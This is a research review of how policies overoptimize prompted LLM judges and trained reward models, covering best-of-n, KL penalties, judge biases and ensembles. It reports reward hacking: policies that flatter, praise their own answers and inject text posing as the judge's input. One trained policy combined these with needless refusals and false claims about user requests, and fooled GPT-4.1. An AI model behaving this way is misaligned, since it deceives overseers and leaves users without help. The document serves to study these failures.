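Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a constitution is "not yet an executable decision rule". Suppose one principle calls for correct answers and another for brief ones, but the correct answer to some question is long. Unless the constitution ranks its principles, the judge has to decide which matters more. The judge also decides whether a principle applies to the prompt and how much weight to give qualities that no principle mentions. Developers who optimize a policy against a constitution are therefore optimizing it against the judge's unwritten priorities.

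In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 operate an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. The city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of this asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and keep them inside for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that confining them longer risked doing more harm than good. Both decisions follow from plausible readings of "harm" in the same law.

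The same researchers adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and asked five open-weight models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. But unanimity among five models is a demanding test. If each model independently departed from a shared interpretation 13% of the time, the five would fail to agree in about half of the conversations.

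The models disagreed much more about some rules. In over 85% of conversations, they split on whether a response indicated "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", wording close to the one-line constitution that worked well for Kundu and colleagues. That constitution may have worked better because the labelling model only had to choose the better of two responses. It is hard to say whether a single ordinary answer, such as one about spreadsheets, indicates any such desire.

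Disagreement between judges shows that the text doesn't fully determine the reward, and that some judges must be misreading it if it has a single correct reading. It doesn't show that a policy could exploit any one of them. Telling all five models to interpret the rules the same way, such as by reading each one narrowly, usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. But a shared instruction will also make judges agree more often when it is wrong for the case.

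*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related problem in law. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals-court judge, consulted a language model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The word can mean reshaping land for its looks or maintaining what already grows there, among other things. The paper argues that the model's answer favours one reading, sidelines the others in dispute, and presents the result as if it were an empirical fact. A language model used as a judge in training makes similar choices at every step, and the model being trained receives only the resulting score.

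*Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests supplementing a constitution with human decisions on varied cases to illustrate what its principles mean. This would probably narrow the range of interpretations, but it would also bring back labelled examples, which developers use to train reward models.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score for a response y into three parts:

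J(y) = r(y) + B(y) + ε

Here r is true quality, B is the judge's bias (points it gives for features that don't make the response better), and ε is random noise. Averaging many grades of the same response shrinks the noise toward zero but doesn't remove the bias. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as average B rising during training while average r stays level or falls.

A small example with invented numbers shows how selection on the total favours bias. Suppose that a policy's responses to a prompt come in three kinds:

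- 89% are ordinary, with a true quality of 5 and no bias, so they score 5.
- 10% are good, with a true quality of 8 and no bias, so they score 8.
- 1% are poor but impressive, with a true quality of 3 and a bias of 6, so they score 9.

Best-of-n picks an impressive response whenever the sample contains one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | Average score | Average true quality | Average bias | Share of picks that are poor but impressive |
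|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.34 | 5.28 | 0.06 | 1% |
| 10 | 7.16 | 6.59 | 0.57 | 10% |
| 18 | 7.80 | 6.80 | 0.99 | 17% |
| 100 | 8.63 | 4.83 | 3.80 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 100% |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only; noise is left out.*

Quality peaks at n = 18 and falls below that of a single unselected response by about n = 78. Yet this judge would correctly rank 90% of random pairs that differ in quality, so it would score respectably on a static benchmark.

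The calculation is the same whether the bias comes from misreading a principle or from an accident in the preference labels. It depends on how often the policy produces overrated responses and how far the scorer overrates them. If the impressive kind made up one response in 10,000 instead of one in 100, quality would stay above its starting level until n reached about 7,800. Written principles could still delay overoptimization by making such responses rarer, even without eliminating them.

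*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* analyses a more general model, in which the score is true value plus an independent error. If extreme errors become rare quickly (a light tail), as with the normal noise in Gao and colleagues' account, stronger selection keeps increasing true value, as long as true value has no upper limit. If extreme errors become rare slowly (a heavy tail) and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then under strong enough selection, responses score highly almost entirely because of large errors, and their average true value returns to that of a random response.

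When errors are independent of response quality, though, selection can never do worse than a random choice. In the invented example it did much worse, because the bias affected only poor responses. A reviewer of the post similarly objects that skilful manipulation of an evaluator is unlikely to behave like independent noise.

### Biases a policy can use

Researchers have documented many biases in language-model judges. Wang and colleagues list preferences for long responses, flattery, responses that contain claims about their own high quality, and particular surface forms. Judges can also favour a response because of where it appears in a comparison (position bias) or because the judge or a related model wrote it (self-preference).

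Some of these biases are more dangerous under search than others. The developer decides which response comes first, so a policy can't learn to exploit position bias. But it can control the length of its responses, and it can learn to flatter or to praise itself. When Wang and colleagues added biases of this kind to a judge, the policies trained against it exploited them in six of eight settings.

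Self-preference is harder to assess. In an ordinary training run, the judge compares only responses from the same policy, so a uniform bonus for familiar text would cancel out. Self-preference could do more damage in the evaluation, where it could hide a fall in quality if the gold reward comes from a model of the same family as the policy.

### Weaknesses that come from reading text

A judge can also fail in ways that a trained reward model with no written standard can't. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines judging as running a language model on x ⊕ C, where x is the material to grade, C is the context, including the instructions, and ⊕ joins them into one input. Because the policy's response is in the same input as the developer's instructions, words in the response can affect how the judge applies the instructions. A trained reward model can also misjudge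 a response, but it has no instructions for the response to interfere with.

People have built inputs that fool judges into giving high scores. A milder version of the problem can arise without a deliberate attack. A response might include a claim that every figure in it has been checked, when accuracy is one of the things the judge has to assess. A good judge would test that claim, but nothing in the input's format prevents the judge from simply accepting it.

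Written principles can be gamed even if the judge reads perfectly. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, if a medical rubric gives a point for telling the patient when to seek emergency care, a policy can earn it by ending every answer with the same stock sentence. The judge is right to award the point, so a more capable judge applying the same criterion wouldn't help. Capping the points for each criterion stops a policy from gaining ever more points from one trait, but still rewards the easiest way of meeting each criterion.

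The developer could ask for "appropriate safety advice" instead, which is closer to the purpose, but the judge would then have to interpret "appropriate." He et al. note that lawmakers face the same choice between rigid rules and broad standards. Courts use precedent and appeals to limit misreadings of a broad standard, but current training pipelines have nothing comparable. More precise wording is therefore harder to misread but easier to satisfy without serving its purpose.

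Constitutional AI trains a reward model on the judge's labels. The reward model learns the judge's misreadings of the principles as if they were correct, and adds errors of its own.

### Errors that policy and judge share

Policies and judges usually learn from similar text, and sometimes they are the same model. If both learned the same false claim, the policy will state it and the judge will accept it. The error is present before optimization begins, and the reward does nothing to correct it.

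The evidence for this is indirect. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges and reward models on Korean and English questions, and found that they often failed to penalize false information and misrepresentations of Korean culture. Pooling the verdicts of several large models improved accuracy only slightly, and the pool still did worse than GPT-4o alone. The researchers attribute this to the models' similar judgments. Their measure of overlap, the variance inflation factor, rose from 10.0 to 16.9 as the pool grew, which means that the share of variation in one model's scores that the other models' scores could predict rose from 90% to 94%.

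Some of that overlap must come from models being right about the same responses. The models also date from 2024, and overlap among judges differs from overlap between a judge and a policy. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that adding more judges will remove their shared errors.

Trained reward models can also inherit gaps in knowledge from pretraining, but human labellers can supply the missing knowledge when they notice an error. A prompted judge gets no such correction unless someone writes the missing fact into its instructions or supplies a reference answer. The judge's gaps overlap most with the policy's when the policy grades its own responses, as in DeepSeek-V4.

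### The argument against any fixed evaluator

Some alignment researchers make a broader argument that applies to human evaluators as well as to networks. Suppose a system searches for the plan or response that will get the highest evaluation. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, and any real evaluator will badly overrate some of them. A strong enough search finds those, because they score higher than honest work. To be safe, the evaluator would have to avoid serious overrating across the whole space of responses, not just be accurate on average. On this argument, a better constitution or a more careful judge only changes which responses the search finds.

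The argument mainly concerns systems whose goal is a high evaluation, so it fits some kinds of optimization better than others. Best-of-n selects purely on the evaluation, but only among n samples. Reinforcement learning uses evaluations to reshape a policy, but the resulting policy need not aim for high evaluations. It might just have acquired habits that tended to score well.

The main reply is that real searches are limited and may never reach the responses that would fool the evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a helper model that directly provides the training signal is more likely to be exploited than one whose output is largely independent of the training goal. Judges and trained reward models both provide that signal directly. But the paper also suggests that developers might be able to control optimization pressure to avoid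 adversarial inputs.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this reply depends on the details. Suppose that responses which fool the judge make up one in 10¹² of what the original policy writes, and that they score one point more than everything else. With best-of-n at n = 10,000, one would turn up about once in 100 million prompts. Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the ideal policy favours high scores by the factor e^(r/β), so the odds of a fooling response become about

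10⁻¹² × e^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, the odds that a response from the ideal policy fools the judge are about two in 100 million. At β = 0.03, they are about 300 to one in favour. The change happens around β = 0.036. Reducing the penalty to about a third of its strength can therefore take it from almost complete protection to almost none, although a real training run may stop well before it reaches the ideal policy.

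*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved more general results. If the scorer's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is light-tailed with no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes true quality grow without limit. If the errors make the reward heavy-tailed, the penalty may not protect quality at all. For a fraction c/t of its responses, a policy can produce errors of at least t, which raises the average reward by about c. As t grows, these responses become so rare that the policy's KL distance from the original shrinks toward zero. The policy can therefore earn arbitrarily high reward for almost no penalty while being no better than the original.

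The two trained reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed. A targeted search for high-scoring inputs to one of them found only small rewards, and the inputs were so improbable under the original policy that using them would have increased KL distance far more than the extra reward justified. This supports the reply for those two models, though they expect real errors not to be independent of quality. They did not test a prompted judge.

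They also point out that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. This slightly favours judges, because a mark out of ten or a weighted share of criteria has a maximum, while a Bradley–Terry score has no built-in limit. But a developer can cap a reward model's score too, and a cap doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization. In the invented example, quality fell even though no response scored above 9.

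Responses that fool the evaluator also may not stay rare. A policy more capable than those Gao and colleagues studied may write persuasive but wrong answers far more often from the start, and a KL penalty does little to discourage answers the original policy already tends to write.

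## Best-of-n sampling: how far each kind of reward can be searched

Best-of-n is the simplest setting for testing these arguments because the policy stays fixed, so if quality falls as n grows, the scorer is the cause. For trained reward models, Gao and colleagues measured gold reward up to n = 60,000 and found that it rose, peaked and then fell. Most studies of prompted judges use 20 candidates or fewer, and the largest uses 128. These studies show how well judges select under light search, but they don't establish the n at which further search starts to lower quality.

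### Agreeing with the gold reward and still choosing badly

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) showed that correlating a judge's scores with reference scores across a whole dataset, as developers often do, can overstate how well the judge selects among responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the stored reference scores that served as the gold reward. But choosing the response it scored highest captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick. It identified the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

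Each score combines the average for the prompt with the response's deviation from that average. Some prompts draw weak answers from every model, so both the judge and the reference score all four responses low. This agreement raises the correlation across the dataset but doesn't help in choosing among the four. Selection depends only on the deviations, which correlated at just 0.27.

Landesberg's figures allow a sharper version of the point. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts, so the overall correlation is

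r = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) · r_within

The second term contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47, so r_between is about 0.53. Replacing the judge's four scores for each prompt with their average would make selection completely random. But the overall correlation, which is the usual check, would be 0.53 × √0.81, or about 0.48, slightly higher than the real judge's 0.47.

Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. When GPT-5 instead compared two responses directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21% on the same 7,000 pairs, so it could evidently distinguish many responses that it had scored the same. But Landesberg also had judges compare every pair among four candidates, and direct comparison did worse than scoring after adjusting for the tokens used.

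The share captured also depends heavily on the judge, ranging from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2 on a shared sample of 500 prompts. The comparison included no trained reward model. In principle, one should have an advantage, because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, and selection depends on those differences. A judge that grades one response at a time has had no such training.

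Most of the four candidates also came from different models or system prompts, which can make them easier to tell apart. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) raises the same concern about RewardBench, where a judge can often identify the better response by its formatting. Developers usually run best-of-n on samples from a single policy. In a pilot that did this with four samples, Landesberg's judge captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement, but the pilot had just 24 prompts, so that figure is unreliable.

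Adding candidates makes the task harder even for a judge whose errors are random. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate when they had to score a verified piece of work above every one of four to seven flawed alternatives than when they faced one alternative at a time. Part of that drop is expected from probability alone, since a judge that gets each comparison right 90% of the time, independently, will score the verified work above all of five alternatives only 59% of the time. This kind of drop isn't overoptimization, because the chosen response can still be better than a random one.

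### The part of the score range that matters at each n

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which scoring errors make selection harmful. Let u be a response's rank under the proxy, from 0 to 1, among everything the policy might write for a prompt, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that rank. The average quality of the best-of-n pick is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

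As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) moves toward u = 1. At n = 64, almost half of all picks come from the top 1% of responses. An extra sample changes the result only if it outscores the current best, and the gain or loss is then the difference in Q between the two ranks, so V can fall only if Q falls somewhere. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls until the top rank, V also has a single peak, at some finite n.

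The n at which harm appears depends on where the downturn lies. If the scorer's fault lies in the top fraction δ of responses, the chance of picking a response from that fraction is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For a fault in the top thousandth, the chance is 1% at n = 10, about 10% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. Selection therefore starts to suffer when n is roughly 1/δ. A test that stops at 32 candidates can easily miss such a fault, and no pool of responses can show what would happen at an n larger than the pool.

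Gui and colleagues also derive what happens as n grows without limit when true quality has a maximum. If errors are independent, light and heavy tails have much the same effects as in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and exponential tails, which lie between the two, make quality level off. Normal errors whose spread depends on the response's quality are more worrying for judges, because the selected response ends up at the quality level where the spread is largest. A judge whose errors vary most on bad responses, perhaps because some of them are polished nonsense, would eventually select bad responses. One simulated scorer with errors of this kind ranked 83% of random pairs correctly, but the quality of the responses it selected still declined.

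The experiments tested trained reward models, not prompted judges. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, performance showed no statistically supported decline as n increased. When one reward model saw only the answers, performance peaked at n = 4 and had fallen six percentage points by n = 256. This decline was no longer statistically supported when the researchers restored the usual chat format but masked the question, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the original decline.

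A second test covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 points by n = 32. Three other models gave worse results from n = 2 onward, including Nemotron-340B, which lost 7.6 points. A large trained reward model can therefore fail under very light search outside the kinds of task it handles well.

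Quality measured among the top-scoring responses predicted almost perfectly where a limit on n would help (AUC 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Ordinary pairwise accuracy did nearly as well, at 0.972. Most reward models that failed on the top-scoring responses were also poor overall, so at n = 32 a model with a good benchmark score seems to carry limited risk of failing on them. That risk could still matter at n = 10,000.

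### Judges and reward models where the answer is known

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Prompted judges and trained reward models chose from the same pools of solutions to mathematics problems, and the gold reward was whether the chosen answer was correct. The judges were asked whether the solving process was correct, and their score was the probability of the word "True". Outcome reward models score a whole solution, while process reward models score its steps.

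| Scorer | Type | MATH500, n = 32 | MATH500, n = 64 | MATH500, n = 128 | GSM8K, n = 128 | Gaokao2023, n = 128 | AIME24, n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 53.0 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.9 | 41.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | Prompted judge | 70.0 | 72.6 | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | Outcome reward model | 54.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 87.6 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
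| INF-ORM, 70B | Outcome reward model | 54.6 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Process reward model | 65.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Process reward model | 36.0 | 31.8 | 31.0 | 57.5 | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| Agentic Verifier, 4B | Trained judge with tools | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

*Percentage of problems for which the selected answer was correct.*

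In the table, scorers that can check mathematics did better than those that can't, and both groups include judges and trained reward models. On MATH500 at n = 128, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge beat a 70-billion-parameter outcome reward model by 17 points, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also a prompted judge, did slightly worse than the outcome models. The process reward model built for mathematics beat the reasoning judge on the other three benchmarks.

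The paper's own system, the Agentic Verifier, did best on three of the four benchmarks. Its headline lead of 25.2 points is over Skywork-V2, and it leads the 70-billion-parameter model by 23.6 points. It was also trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect and could run Python, so its lead can't be attributed to written instructions alone.

Accuracy on MATH500 mostly changed by less than about two points between n = 32 and n = 128, which is near the sampling error for 500 problems. The clearest decline was with EurusPRM-Stage2, a trained reward model, where accuracy fell 5 points on MATH500 and 8.5 on GSM8K. With prompted judges, accuracy never fell by more than two points except on AIME24, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points. Accuracy also held steady with the better reward models, so the results don't show that judges as a class can be searched further than reward models.

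Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case for judges, because a judge that reasons can solve the problem itself and compare answers. This helps protect it from fluent arguments for wrong answers, but only if it can solve the problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), which used programming problems with unit tests as the gold reward, asking judges to commit to their own solution first helped those that could do the task and hurt a small one that couldn't. A principle such as "be tactful without being evasive" doesn't give the judge a problem to solve, so the judge lacks this protection against a persuasive response.

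In mathematics, the judge's question and the gold reward also express nearly the same standard, which is hard to arrange with open-ended principles.

Clearer instructions may not help selection as much as they appear to. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* had judges from several model families grade the same 1,920 programs under strict and lenient instructions, and selected the best of 16. The instruction determined whether the judges' scores overstated or understated the quality of the selected programs. But best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so better wording improves selection only if it changes which response ranks first. An instruction that lowers every score by the same amount can make inflated scores more accurate, but the same response is still selected.

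### Splitting the judgement and averaging judges

When there is no answer to check against, a developer can judge an attempt by asking several narrower questions about it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench V2, where agents carry out long command-line tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether an attempt met all the requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of errors. Each criterion alone ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 75.2% to 76.4% of the time, and their average did so 78.3% of the time.

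The gain is small, and part of it may come from averaging more verdicts rather than from splitting the question. Averaging 16 repeats of the same evaluation raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Unlike repetition, separate criteria can also reduce the judge's bias if each one makes the judge check something that an overall verdict would miss.

Kwok and colleagues also replaced the judge's most likely mark with the average of all possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. In one example, a judge using marks from 1 to 5 scored the correct attempt higher in 12 of 100 runs and tied in the other 88. The weighted average on a 20-point scale was higher for the correct attempt in 77 runs and for the wrong one in 23. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices, so the finer score carried extra information. It also removes the ties that stop a search from going further,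 which exposes any faults at the top of the judge's range.

The selection tests used at most 20 attempts per task, too few to reveal such faults. In the main test on Terminal-Bench V2, choosing among five attempts by the judge's scores raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so the judge captured 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the judge chose among three attempts and captured about 25% of the possible gain.

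Developers can also average the scores of several different judges. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) explain why this has a limit. If J judges make errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, their mean score has an error variance of

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J )

Adding judges shrinks the first term toward zero, but the second approaches ρσ². The panel is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges, which never exceeds 1/ρ when ρ is positive. With a correlation of 0.5, four judges count as 1.6 and a hundred as just under 2.

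Under assumptions that rule out heavy-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab also show that selection can inflate the winner's average score by at most √(2v·log n), where v is a bound related to the error variance. If a panel is equivalent to 1.5 independent judges, v falls by a third, and the limit on inflation with 1,000 candidates is the same as for a single judge with 100. This is only an upper bound, but it shows that a panel with shared errors can allow a useful amount of extra search, though it doesn't make search safe.

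Agreement among the judges can't show how much error they share. If every judge overrates a response by the same amount, their scores are the same as they would be if the response really were that much better. Distinguishing these cases requires an outside measure of quality, and noise in that measure can itself look like a shared error.

In one of their tests, a panel of four models was worth about 1.5 independent ones. In another, five models scored 32 answers from a very small policy to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Selecting the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, although the 32 answers included a correct one for about 37%. Averaging the five scores beat using a single scorer by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The panels in these tests included trained reward models, so the figures don't describe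 a panel of judges reading principles.

Judges given the same constitution could share even more errors, because an ambiguous sentence may mislead all of them in the same way. A constitutional judge and a trained reward model have different sources of error, so averaging their scores might help more than adding a second judge, but these experiments didn't test that combination.

### The missing comparison

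I found no study that plots gold reward against n for both a judge reading principles and a trained reward model, and the closest studies leave large gaps.

| Study | What scored the responses | Gold reward | Largest n | KL distance at that n | Gold quality as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Trained reward models | Larger reward model | 60,000 | 10.0 | Rises, peaks and falls |
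| Gui and colleagues, mathematics | Trained reward models | Correct answers | 256 | 4.5 | No supported fall with normal input |
| Gui and colleagues, five tasks | Trained reward models | Correct answers or tests | 32 | 2.5 | Falls for some models in code |
| Zhang and colleagues | Judges and trained reward models | Correct answers | 128 | 3.9 | Mostly flat; falls for some reward models |
| Landesberg | Judges | Stored reference scores | 4 | 0.6 | Only one n tested |
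| Kwok and colleagues | Judge with three criteria | Task success | 20 | 2.0 | No curve over n |

*KL distance in nats, from the standard formula, which gives an upper limit.*

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested trained reward models and prompted judges on the same human preferences, and its public release includes the pools of 32 responses that Gui and colleagues used. As a first step that needs little new data, researchers could run judges on those pools and plot both kinds of scorer on one chart, though only up to n = 32 and only for tasks with checkable answers.

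The full experiment would have one policy write perhaps 10,000 responses to each of several hundred open-ended prompts. Four scorers built from the same pretrained network would then rank them:

- a judge that reads the principles
- a reward model fitted to preference labels that follow the same principles
- a reward model fitted to labels that the judge produced
- an instructable reward model like *RewardAnything*, fitted to the same preferences with the principles as part of its input

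Comparing the judge with the reward model fitted to its labels would show whether having the constitution present during scoring helps. Comparing the two scorers fitted to the same preferences would show what the constitution adds to a trained network. The judge should give finely graded scores so that ties don't end the search early.

With 300 prompts, each scorer would have to grade three million responses, and the cost of that many judge calls probably helps explain why existing studies stop early. The gold evaluation could be much smaller because V(n) depends only on Q(u), so evaluators could grade just a sample of responses from across each scorer's ranking, mostly near the top. If quality started falling within the top 1% of the reward model's ranking but kept rising through the top 0.01% of the judge's, the judge could be searched roughly a hundred times further.

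## Reinforcement learning: what written criteria and reasoning add to a judge

Best-of-n can only select among responses that the original policy writes, but reinforcement learning can lead a policy to produce responses it would almost never have written at the start. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against judges that differed in size, in whether they reasoned in writing and in whether they were given a rubric. Raychev and colleagues varied size and reasoning. Judges that reasoned outperformed those that didn't in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but usually did worse in Raychev and colleagues'.

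### Judges fitted to a larger judge's scores

Liu and colleagues adapted the design of Gao and colleagues. In Liu's study, the gold reward came from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which read a request and a response, reasoned at length and gave a score from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 such scores to train smaller judges, starting from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

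The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores, a method called distillation. They then practised by reinforcement learning. With ŝ for the judge's score and s for the gold judge's, the reward was

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

An exact match scores 1, and an error of three points scores 0.89. This last stage mostly improved formatting, cutting the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

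The judges then supplied the reward for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples eight responses to a prompt and gives response i an advantage of

(rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Because of the division, only relative differences in score matter. If four responses score 8.98 and four score 8.99, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had scored 3 and four had scored 8. When a policy is already close to the maximum score, tiny differences in the judge's scores therefore affect it as strongly as large ones did earlier. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, during which the gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts.

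Every judge's prompt in the study also included the same short written standard. The standard ranks precise execution of the request first, followed by helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness, and it requires very low marks for any response crafted to win a high score. Because every judge had this text, the experiment can't show what the text contributes. A judge that trains on 164,000 scores with identical rules in every prompt may also learn to predict the scores without using the rules much.

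### Rubrics improved the judge but not the outcome

Every non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking by the end of training. The scores the judges gave climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while gold reward rose and then fell. With larger judges, gold reward peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented the hacking.

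They then gave the smaller judge a rubric for each prompt. The gold judge wrote the rubrics from the prompt and the general rules, and the smaller judge read them during training and while grading the policy. The researchers measured the two judges' agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. The rubrics raised alpha from 41.73 to 60.90 before the smaller judge had trained on any scores, and from 87.82 to 89.72 afterwards. Policies trained against the rubric-reading judge still hacked it in much the same way.

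This is evidence that adding specific criteria is not enough to prevent overoptimization, but it leaves much of the case for rubrics untested. The judge read a list of criteria but returned one overall score, so there was no cap on how much a single trait could raise it. The rubrics were also written from the prompt alone, before the policy had found any exploits. In *Chasing the Tail*, policies trained with rubrics of that sort peaked early, and repeatedly refining the rubrics on excellent responses delayed the decline. Once the judge had trained on the gold scores, the rubric could add little. The criteria made the largest difference to the untuned judge's verdicts, but Liu and colleagues report no policy trained against that judge with a rubric.

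### High gold scores through deception

Gold reward kept rising with distilled reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, gold reward eventually fell, but from a higher peak and less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the responses behind the late surge. The policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to consistently combine needless refusals, praise for its own answer, and text posing as part of the judge's input (prompt injection). A user with an ordinary writing request would have received no useful help. The gold judge gave such responses high marks despite the rule against responses crafted to win a high score, and several attempts to fix its prompt failed.

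The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, pairwise reasoning judge (8B) | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, scoring reasoning judge (4B) | 89.6 | 39.1 |
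| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

*Percentage score on Arena-Hard-V2, adjusted for style. A pairwise judge compares two responses; a scoring judge grades one.*

On this evidence, an 8-billion-parameter model writes about as well as some of the strongest models of 2025. The policy trained against a pairwise judge also ranks just behind o3 on hard prompts, including software and mathematics problems. It used similar tactics and also made false claims about what the user had asked for, which GPT-4.1 tended to accept as real requirements. The two policies trained from Qwen models did not score as high, and the researchers suspect the starting models explain the difference.

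### What a deceived gold judge does to a curve

A gold judge has biases of its own. Over any stretch of training,

change in gold reward = change in true quality + change in the gold judge's bias

and a plot of gold reward contains only the sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy gradually replaces honest responses with deceptive ones. Every judge scores the honest responses at their true quality of 6. The deceptive ones have a true quality of 1, but the training judge gives them 9. One gold judge also gives them 9, while another mostly sees through them and gives 2.

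| Share of deceptive responses | Proxy reward | True quality | Gold reward, judge deceived | Gold reward, judge not deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 25% | 6.75 | 4.75 | 6.75 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 7.50 | 3.50 | 7.50 | 4.00 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 2.00 |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

Because the policy deceives the gold judge, the gold curve looks the same as it would under a perfectly robust reward. A rising gold curve can therefore mean either that the policy is improving or that the gold judge shares the training judge's weaknesses. A falling curve is more informative because it shows that the policy is moving toward responses on which the two judges disagree, so the collapse under non-reasoning judges is stronger evidence than the continued rise under distilled judges.

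Even a curve that turns down can overstate how far a search can safely go when the gold reward is a model, as it is in the curves of Gao and colleagues. At the peak of gold reward, the two changes on the right of the equation cancel. If the gold judge's bias is still growing at that point, true quality is already falling.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* measured how far such errors carry over to other judges, using mathematics problems with known answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts, in a format that kept its accuracy low by suppressing written reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. Judges from other families also accepted more of its wrong answers after training: Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma-3-12B's from 76% to 92%. A panel that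 required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. These rates imply that a researcher using Gemma as the gold judge would have seen the overall pass rate rise from about 81% to 93% and wrongly reported progress.

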